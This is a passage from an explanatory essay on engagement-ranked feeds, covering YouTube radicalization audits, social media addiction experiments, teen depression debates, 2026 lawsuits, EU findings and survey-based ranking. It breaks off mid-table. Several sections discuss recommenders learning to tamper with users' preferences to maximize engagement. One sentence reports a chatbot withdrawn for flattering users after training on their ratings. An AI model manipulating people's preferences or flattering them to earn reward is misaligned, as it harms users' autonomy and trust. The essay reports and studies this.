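Hosseinmardi and colleagues wanted to know what real users would have watched if they had followed the recommendations. From the browsing records of nearly 88,000 Americans, they picked 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations in different ways.

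The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched. After about 30 of these videos, far-right videos had almost vanished from the recommendations beside the player, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

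This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing partisans towards the extremes in early 2023, at least on desktop computers, but it doesn't show how they became partisans. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between a person's viewing and the recommendations as the person's own preference, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped to form that preference. Automated accounts also have no opinions, so experiments with them can't measure whether recommendations change what people think.

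Moderate recommendations don't rule out tampering either. The simulated recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study polarized left-wing users by showing them right-wing posts. An audit that compared those posts with the users' own choices would have found a moderating influence. There is no sign that YouTube does this, but an audit of slant alone would not detect it.

### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

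Researchers need human viewers to find out whether recommendations change opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site the researchers built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, one group saw four recommendations, two on each side of the issue. The other group saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed.

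The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos was 12 percentage points lower among conservatives' choices and 6 points higher among liberals'. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The clearest exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video to the right by 0.05.

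The first video affected opinions more than the recommendations did. Moderates who started with a conservative video and those who started with a liberal one ended up differing in their opinions by two or three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. A session averaging 23 minutes was evidently long enough for videos to persuade people, so short sessions probably don't explain the weak effect of the recommendations. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and showed some viewers steadily more extreme ones, which also had little effect on opinions.

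Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof has shifted to people who claim that algorithms cause polarization. That is reasonable for claims that YouTube quickly radicalizes viewers en masse. But Tufekci and Russell described a process that could take months, and it may affect only a few people. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in 100 halfway across the scale, the average would move by only 0.005, too little for any of these experiments to detect. On a platform with more than two billion monthly users, one in 100 is over 20 million people.

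### Would the gains be too small to find?

Zach Freitas-Groff, who quoted Russell's passage in a 2021 blog post, expected any gain from changing people's tastes to be too small to detect amid the noise, and much smaller than the gain from serving their present tastes. He also distinguished changing people's tastes from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches all its videos has become more predictable, but may have wanted such videos all along.

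A platform can detect effects too small to see in one person's clicks by comparing large groups of users. If an opposing post permanently raised the strong-left user's chance of clicking each later left-wing post by only 0.1 percentage points, the platform would lose 0.3 clicks at first and need 300 later left-wing posts to regain them. Over those 300 posts, one person's clicks would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8.5, which would hide a gain of 0.3. But that gain is 0.035 standard deviations, so by the formula n = 16 / d², a company could detect it in an experiment with about 13,000 people in each group.

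That test assumes the company already knows which post to try. A ranker would have to learn which of millions of posts change which users, and in what direction, and it would immediately lose clicks by showing unwelcome posts. Freitas-Groff's point about present tastes is therefore the stronger one, especially for rankers credited only for engagement within a few hours.

One reader replied with the example of Facebook's notification system. The system would, at least in theory, have had an incentive to change users' preferences if the information it received about users reflected those preferences. But the reader added that Facebook's paper didn't show whether a myopic method would have done just as well.

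Others took up the question in a discussion of *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a video by Jordan Harrod. One commenter thought it made no difference whether a model radicalized people "intentionally", provided that changing their preferences helped it do well in training. Someone replied by asking, without the word "intention", whether training would select a model that showed less extreme political content if such content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would select the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks right away.

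This is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering, under which a recommender tampers if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This is the right test of Russell's claim, but no published study has applied it to a deployed feed. The YouTube evidence gives no reason to expect that its feed would meet the definition, since the recommendations mostly followed people's existing tastes.

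The remedy depends on the answer. If extreme posts spread because they get clicks today, shortening the ranker's horizon will do nothing about them, and the company would have to change what it rewards. If the ranker promotes them because they make people easier to predict next month, a shorter horizon might help.

### What the platforms could find out

Only the company that runs a feed has records of what it has shown each person over several years and how it was trained. If the company has kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, it could show that group and users of the ranked feed the same randomly chosen posts for a day and compare their clicks. If the ranked feed had changed people's tastes, the two groups would respond differently. The company could also check whether people on the ranked feed had become easier to predict and more extreme, as Russell's claim implies. It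 would have to account for people who had left, because a feed can also end up with predictable users by driving the others away.

To find out whether training had rewarded the change, the company could train two rankers that differed only in how far ahead they counted rewards, and compare their recommendations. It could also train one ranker on simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations and another on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed.

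Carroll and colleagues propose building such simulated users by training a model on a platform's records of what it showed people and what they chose. The company could then use the model to estimate how a new ranker would change people's tastes before launching it. In their simulation, the model predicted users' tastes nearly as well as a method that was given the exact rules for how those tastes changed. Real people would be harder to model, because their tastes also change for reasons that a platform never records. The model also infers tastes from choices, so if someone keeps clicking on posts they regret opening, it could wrongly infer that they have come to like those posts.

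## Do feeds cause compulsive use and harm well-being?

Someone who keeps clicking on posts they regret opening may find it hard to stop, rather than having acquired a new taste. Critics usually call this addiction, but people use that word for several things, and researchers measure each of them differently.

Heavy use is simpler to measure than regretted use, self-control problems or clinical addiction, because a phone can log the minutes. It isn't a problem in itself, since someone who spends three hours a day on YouTube may be learning the cello. Regretted use is time that people wish they had spent differently, and surveys measure it by asking how much they would ideally use their phones. A self-control problem means using an app more than one would have chosen in advance. Researchers measure it by offering people a way to restrict their future use and seeing whether they accept. A diagnosis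 of clinical addiction requires that someone has trouble controlling the behavior and persists despite harmful consequences. The standard American manual of mental disorders, DSM-5, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but does not include addiction to social media.

Estimates of problematic phone use depend heavily on the measure. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report a survey of 1,933 American adults. More than half felt they used their phones too much, about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and 19 per cent thought their phones made their lives worse. Eighty-four per cent often or always experienced at least one sign of what the survey classed as moderate addiction, and 41 per cent at least one sign of severe addiction. But the signs included checking one's phone on waking,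 which over 70 per cent of people did. Neither the 19 per cent figure nor the 84 per cent figure is a rate of clinical addiction.

### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

The people in that survey were part of an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) first described in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020, the researchers recruited Android users through Facebook and Instagram ads and recorded their screen time with an app. They studied use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and tested separately for habit and lack of self-control, which economists treat as the two components of addiction.

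To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Cutting back also made it easier to keep use down after the payments stopped. The group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, they let another random group set daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it. In the two-selves model, this let the reflective self constrain the impulsive one. Participants weren't paid to set limits, yet 89 per cent of the group used the feature and 78 per cent kept limits that constrained their use until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.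 On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks, though people who could easily limit their own use would have little reason to do so.

Habit makes a self-control problem worse, because an extra half-hour today makes tomorrow's half-hour harder to resist. The results of the payments give a rough idea of how much worse. The initial cut of 56 minutes led to cuts of 19 and then 12. If the effect goes on shrinking by the same ratio every three weeks, the later cuts add up to

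19 / (1 − 12/19) ≈ 52 minutes

or about 0.92 minutes for every minute of the original cut. A permanent cut of 22 minutes a day would therefore grow to about 22 × 1.92, or 42 minutes, as the habit weakened. The economists' own model is more elaborate and gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of all use of the six apps. The average conceals wide differences. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

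The 31 per cent is a prediction from a model, and it fits poorly with one result of the experiment. The effect of the limits declined slightly over the 12 weeks, but it should have grown if weakening habits amplified it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people lost some motivation. They also expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect than walking participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, as they did. On the other hand, the estimate rises when they reweight the sample to resemble the American population, and the experiment took place before short videos had spread to most platforms.

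People also seem to regret the extra time only mildly. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, that is about 27 cents an hour. Across all American users, the loss is roughly $20 billion a year, but estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Most people who overuse an app would still rather have it than not, at least if everyone they know has it too.

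### How people feel when they quit

Researchers can also study whether people feel better after using social media less. In the table, a positive number is an improvement in an index of well-being or emotional state, which differs somewhat between studies.

| What people did | For how long | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Cut use by 56 minutes a day for money | 3 weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Cut use by 24 minutes a day with limits | up to 6 weeks | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |
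| Quit Facebook in 2018 | 4 weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Quit Facebook before the 2020 election | 5 extra weeks | +0.06 SD |
| Quit Instagram before the 2020 election | 5 extra weeks | +0.04 SD |

The last two results come from a study of more than 35,000 participants that academics ran with Meta and published in 2025. One group deactivated its accounts for six weeks and the control group for only the first week, so the figures describe the effect of five more weeks away. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, pointed out that the Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple effects. Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts the two effects at 15 to 22 per cent of the benefit of the average psychological intervention.

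An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 52 per cent of it. Most people would not notice such a change in themselves. But the same average could arise if one person in ten had a large improvement of 0.6 SD and everyone else stayed the same. There is some evidence of uneven effects in the digital addiction experiment, where both treatments did more for people who had wanted to cut down and who had scored higher on the addiction survey at the start.

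In that experiment, people who received the payments found it easier to concentrate and were less distracted, but the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were indistinguishable from zero. People in both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones longer than they intended. So the experiment is better evidence that social media wastes people's time than that it makes them miserable.

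People in experiments of this kind inevitably know that they have quit. Some will have read that social media is bad for them, and may report feeling better partly because they expect to. There is also an opposite bias, since someone who leaves Instagram while their friends stay on it may feel left out.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

That second bias could be large. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured it among more than 1,000 American college students, using a series of offers designed so that students did best by answering honestly.

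Researchers first asked university students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the students to consider the same choice, assuming that all the other participants at their university had been paid to quit. Finally, the students decided whether to have every participant's account deactivated at once, including their own. The researchers said they would carry out this mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

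| Average payment a student required | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| To quit when the other participants were quitting | $39 | $37 |
| To have everyone quit, including themselves | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that students would pay for the mass deactivation. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay something for it.

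These answers are consistent if being left out is unpleasant. If a world in which nobody at the university uses TikTok is worth zero, then using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 (the last row), and quitting alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. The average student would be better off if nobody there used TikTok, but as long as others do, using it is better than quitting alone. The most common reason people gave for staying on platforms they wanted gone was fear of missing out.

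This weakens a protection that users seemed to have. In the two-selves model, people leave once a feed's value to them drops below zero, so a platform can't push it much lower. In a collective trap, they stay until the feed is worse than being left out, so the platform can make it considerably worse before they leave.

The sample may exaggerate the problem. Only 57 per cent of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are happy with an app may be less inclined to join. Students also had reason to doubt that the mass deactivation would happen. On average, those in the Instagram study gave it a 45 per cent chance, although students who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. The results may also reflect disapproval of technology companies, or of other people staring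 at their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps and found that students wanted to keep them. This rules out a quirk of the method, but not the possibility that students disapprove of TikTok, because hardly anyone disapproves of maps.

This kind of trap can arise without a self-control problem or a ranking algorithm. People could be trapped in a chronological feed if their friends were all using it.

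### Is it the ranking or the rest of the app?

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses messages, notifications, endless scroll and other people's holiday photos as well as the ranking, so none of the effects on well-being described so far can be attributed to ranking alone.

One study found that Facebook harmed college students' mental health at a time when it did hardly any ranking. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used the fact that Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so those students were mostly looking up one another's profiles. Braghieri and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavorably with their peers.

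Ranking increases the time people spend on platforms, as long-running comparisons with users kept on chronological feeds show, but people may welcome some of the extra time. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the difference between entertaining and addictive features, and suggest asking what people would choose in advance. If a feature is merely entertaining, people will want to allow themselves more time with it, but if it is addictive, they will want to restrict their future use.

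The limit-setting experiment could supply that research if it included two kinds of feed. Suppose one group spends 60 minutes a day on a ranked feed and another spends 45 on a chronological one, and researchers then offer limits to both. If limits cut both groups' time to 40 minutes, all 15 of the ranked group's extra minutes came from a lack of self-control. If the times fall to 55 and 40, people wanted the extra 15 minutes. A company could run this test in a few months.

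Existing experiments suggest that ranking has small effects on mood. Posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm caused more negative feelings than chronological posts did, at least briefly. The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not detectably change well-being, though none was designed to help people stop scrolling.

Endless scroll probably matters because it removes the points where a person would decide whether to go on. Notifications bring back people who had already stopped. Neither would do much with a dull feed, and even the best ranking would be less effective at keeping people on the feed if they had to request each new page. Because these features and the ranking work together, there may be no fixed share of compulsive use attributable to the ranking.

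A short delay may be enough to interrupt compulsive use. In the digital addiction experiment, some participants could extend a limit only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. The idea is that temptation fades quickly, so people who have to wait even two minutes to open an app will choose more as they would have in advance. The limits that Apple and Google build into phones mostly let people override them immediately.

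According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), Bloomberg reported on an internal review which found that TikTok had kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 had been in that group. One death can't show what the changes would have done, but comparing the control group with other users could help isolate the effect of ranking, because both groups had the same app, notifications and scroll.

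### The dispute over teenagers

Most of these experiments studied adults. The average participant in the digital addiction experiment was 34. Results were similar for participants under 30, but Allcott and colleagues say their data provide no direct evidence about anyone under 18. They note that teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, but may also benefit more from social media.

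Concern about teenagers grew out of a rise in depression. In the US government's yearly survey of drug use and health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8 per cent in 2009 to about 16 per cent in 2019. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media, which spread in the same years, are a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness. Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, was more cautious about causes in a 2023 advisory. He noted that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety, and said that nobody could yet conclude the platforms were safe enough for children.

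A committee of the US National Academies reviewed much the same research in 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made a similar case in a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*. She wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and found a mixture of small, absent and inconsistent associations. She added that studies that follow teenagers over time tend to suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently.

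The two sides also read the experiments differently. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect on mental health that was indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that this average combined breaks of a few days, when people may suffer something like withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which tended to help. The longer experiments in the table above support Haidt and Rausch. Their estimates are all positive, though not all are statistically significant.

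But the estimates are too small to explain most of the trend. If symptoms of depression follow a bell curve and the threshold for an episode stays the same, the average must increase by about 0.4 SD for the share above the threshold to rise from 8 to 16 per cent. Quitting social media improved adults' well-being by 0.04 to 0.09 SD. If teenagers respond about as much as adults, that is between a tenth and a quarter of the required change.

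Under the same assumptions, a shift of 0.09 SD would raise the share of teenagers with depression from 8 per cent to about 9.4 per cent, or some 350,000 more teenagers among the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17. People who accept this estimate could therefore reasonably call the effect either a minor influence on the average teenager or a serious public health problem.

Haidt's best answer to the arithmetic is that the harm is collective. If everyone at a school socializes through Instagram, a girl who quits alone doesn't get back the social life she would have had if nobody used it. The study by Bursztyn and colleagues makes this more plausible, though its participants were in college. Studies that changed a whole group's use at once would be better evidence. Allcott and colleagues point to a growing number of studies in which school phone restrictions improved students' well-being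 or academic performance. These restrictions also stop games and text messages during lessons, so they are weak evidence about feeds.

Governments have begun to make larger changes. Australia passed a law in 2024 to keep children under 16 off the major platforms entirely. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed the same year, lets teenagers keep using the apps but prohibits algorithmic feeds for under-18s unless their parents consent. If both laws work as intended, comparing their effects would give some indication of how much of the harm comes from ranking. On present evidence, social media probably does a little harm to the average teenager and much more to some, but nobody has shown that engagement ranking caused the rise in depression.

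### What the courts heard

Juries can decide lawsuits over these platforms without settling that dispute. On 25 March 2026, in the first of thousands of similar suits to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Jurors in such a case decide whether a company's design more likely than not harmed one person. They can be right about that without knowing how many other people the design has harmed or which parts of it would have to change.

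The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico, and campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) celebrated both. New Mexico's suit against Meta was largely about the sexual exploitation of children and Meta's public statements about safety, so it has less bearing on compulsive use.

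A teenager from Florida settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped the case against Meta days before a second addiction trial was due to begin (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

The trial that opened in Oakland, California, in August might have established more about what Meta knew, but the company settled before the jury ruled. The case, brought by four states, concerned whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The states said Meta knew that its products contributed to addiction (Lecher 2026, *Meta to pay $17 billion*). Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta, testified in the first week. Meta settled on 26 August, less than ten days after the trial began, and admitted no wrongdoing.

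According to court filings that became public in November 2025 and were reported by Reuters, Meta ran an internal study in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and has said it did so because the method was flawed. The finding points in the same direction as the academic experiments, so it adds little to what outsiders know about harm. It matters mainly as evidence that people at the company had seen a warning, which is relevant to whether the problem was a failure of specification or of business aims.

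Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable restrictions and payments. Meta will limit teenagers' night-time access and daily use, send them fewer notifications at night, prompt them to take breaks, hide like counts and offer the option of a chronological feed. The agreement does not address endless scroll, and lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

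Researchers probably won't learn much about ranking from these changes, because teenagers who choose the chronological feed will differ from those who don't, and most of the other changes will affect everyone at about the same time. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently must keep the auditor's reports confidential.

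### Europe's case against the ranking

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke it, partly because endless scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

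In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, covering autoplay, notifications, endless scroll and personalized recommendations together. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) says the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommender less oriented towards engagement. It also calls the basis for the finding contestable.

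A third finding, on 6 November, concerned TikTok's ranking alone. Officials told Martin and other reporters that no European regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. They complain that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok shows. They deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless one at a time. They say hundreds in a row do damage, especially to young and vulnerable people.

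The Commission also tested ways for users to change what they see, and found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. If that is right, a user who has recognized the problem can't easily correct it, and a time limit wouldn't fix it either, because the problem comes from the ranking. Someone could spend only 20 minutes a day on TikTok and see little except videos about extreme dieting.

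The Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, examined about 20,000 videos, and consulted psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. This is good evidence about what the feed shows. The claim that the feed causes harm rests more on expert judgment, and outsiders can't easily check it because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

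## What happened when platforms tried to rank by value instead of engagement?

The European Commission wants Meta to make its recommender less oriented towards engagement. Meta and YouTube have been adding other goals to their rankings for years, mostly by asking users what they thought of particular posts or videos. The systems they describe keep the engagement score and add a prediction of how much users would say they valued each item.

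### How an answer gets into the score

A platform asks a few people about a few posts and predicts what everyone else would have said, because people can't rate a post before seeing it and hardly anyone will rate every post afterwards.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company estimates whether Reels, Facebook's short videos, match users' interests. Each day Meta asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no to make them less noisy, then train a small model to predict them. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, such as the probability of a like, and information about the user and the video. The small model can then estimate how likely any user is to say yes to any video,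 even if that user has never answered a survey.

The estimate becomes one more term in the weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ + wₛpₛ

Here pₛ is the predicted probability of a good answer and wₛ is the weight the company chooses to give it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have no agreed way to find the weights that best keep people coming back.

*Retentive Relevance*, by another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), describes a more cautious rule that changes a video's score only when the survey model's prediction, pₛ, is fairly high or fairly low. A video gets a fixed bonus if pₛ is above 0.76. If pₛ is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − pₛ), where β is a number the engineers choose, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. Videos in between keep their old scores.

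The company then runs an A/B test. The most informative version keeps a "holdback" group on the old ranking for six months or more, because people can take that long to drift away from a feed or return to it.

### Weak predictions and missing answers

Before the survey model, Meta used rules of thumb to guess which videos matched a user's interests. When those rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the survey model. The survey model also finds 66.1 per cent of the matching videos, up from 45.4 per cent, and its overall accuracy is 71.5 per cent, up from 59.5 per cent.

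Together, these figures imply that about 39 per cent of the videos were matches. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rules would pick out about 370, including 180 real matches, and the new survey model about 410, including 260. The survey model is clearly better, but the old rules were a very poor starting point. Answering "no match" every time would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules were.

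Predictions of survey answers are usually weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. Such predictions are still useful when a ranker has many posts to choose from. If predictions and ratings both follow bell curves, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would get ratings averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for all posts.

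However, using engagement predictions as inputs has a drawback. In the two-selves model, a deeply interesting post and a moreish one can keep someone scrolling for equally long. If the survey model's other inputs are also the same for both posts, it must give them the same pₛ, even if people would rate them very differently.

The people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Heavy users would approve of 80 per cent of what they see and light users of 40 per cent, so the true average is 60 per cent. But 10 per cent of the heavy users answer, compared with 2 per cent of the light users. The platform gets 120 answers, of which 88 are favorable, and concludes that people approve of 73 per cent of what they see.

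The usual correction is to weight each answer by 1/π, where π is the probability that someone with the respondent's characteristics responds. Each heavy user's answer then counts 10 times and each light user's 50 times, which gives (800 + 400) / 2,000, or 60 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated π from age, region and past use of the platform, among other things. They also surveyed people about videos they had skipped, since a survey of watched videos alone would miss much of what people dislike. Weighting can't correct for traits the company doesn't record, so if only the contented light users answer, the estimate will still be too high.

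Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that users often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People also rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered "not good" and four kinds of good, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose its question to get a particular result. Former employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

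### From clickbait to "worth your time"

Facebook first used surveys to identify a problem with its feed rather than to score posts. In 2014 it asked people which headlines they preferred, and 80 per cent of the time they chose ones that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explain in *News Feed FYI* that Facebook then began to demote links that people clicked on and quickly left, and links that got many clicks but few likes or comments. This remedy still relied on people's behavior, and it worked only in part. In *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016), Facebook acknowledged that publishers were still using clickbait headlines and announced a second attempt.

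By then, Facebook was using ratings to rank stories. It asked tens of thousands of people a day to rate, from one to five stars, how much they had wanted to see particular stories. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) reports that people had a better experience when the top stories were ones they would both rate highly and engage with, so Facebook began to combine predictions of both.

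In 2019 Facebook introduced the survey question "Is this post worth your time?" It began using the answers to rank links in May and photos and videos in August (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). A year later it was also using surveys to predict what people would rather not see. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) announced tests of further questions, such as whether a post was inspirational, and said engagement would remain one of many signals. These announcements contain no measured gains, but Cunningham and colleagues found one in leaked documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

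When YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Watch time still included hours that people regretted, so YouTube began surveying viewers. It explained in 2021 that it uses their answers to measure "valued watchtime", counting only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. A model predicts ratings for people who don't answer, and engineers keep some real answers out of its training to check its accuracy.

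YouTube sometimes overrules these ratings. It points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and it demotes such videos anyway, using the judgments of trained evaluators. (Approval can mislead the makers of chatbots too: in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, having trained it partly on their thumbs-up ratings.)

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube does still list clicks, watch time and shares among its signals. It doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the star ratings count compared with these signals.

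### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Mosseri's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor posts that friends were likely to discuss with each other, and would show fewer videos and articles from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook. At the end of that month, Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported that changes to the feed had reduced that time by roughly 5 per cent.

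Facebook also had another motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), who reviewed internal documents, report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that employees feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and set the first weights in little more than a month. To set them, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and combined the answers with its own experiments. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned 5, and a substantive comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook reduced the points when people were less closely connected. For strangers, for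 example, it multiplied them by 0.3.

So MSI did draw on surveys of what people valued, but the surveys asked about types of interaction, not the posts the formula would promote. The weights also didn't always match the answers. Many people said they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet the formula gave a reshare with a few added words as much weight as a substantial comment.

The results soon worried people outside the company. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals struggled. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had received 16,000 comments, many of them criticizing it or arguing about race. If half of them were long enough to earn 30 points each, those comments were worth as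 much as 240,000 likes from the same people. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and so had a reason to complain, but a Facebook researcher checked that November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other publishers.

Political parties also complained. One in Poland estimated that the change had increased the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry posts more reach.

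Experiments on users found much smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. Another test surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. The change seems to have missed its stated aim, but this doesn't contradict the warnings about outrage. If publishers and parties wrote angrier posts because of the new formula, those posts also reached people still on the old one, so comparing the two groups would miss that harm. Experiments on individual users generally miss harms that reach both groups.

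### Undoing the weights

The change helped the business for a while. Daily use mostly rose in 2018, but by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that favoring MSI no longer increased visits. Facebook then spent several years dismantling parts of the formula. The dates below come from Hagey and Horwitz; Merrill and Oremus (2021), *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*; and Stepanov and Gupta (2021), *Political Content in Feeds*, a company announcement with updates up to 2025.

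| Date | Change |
|---|---|
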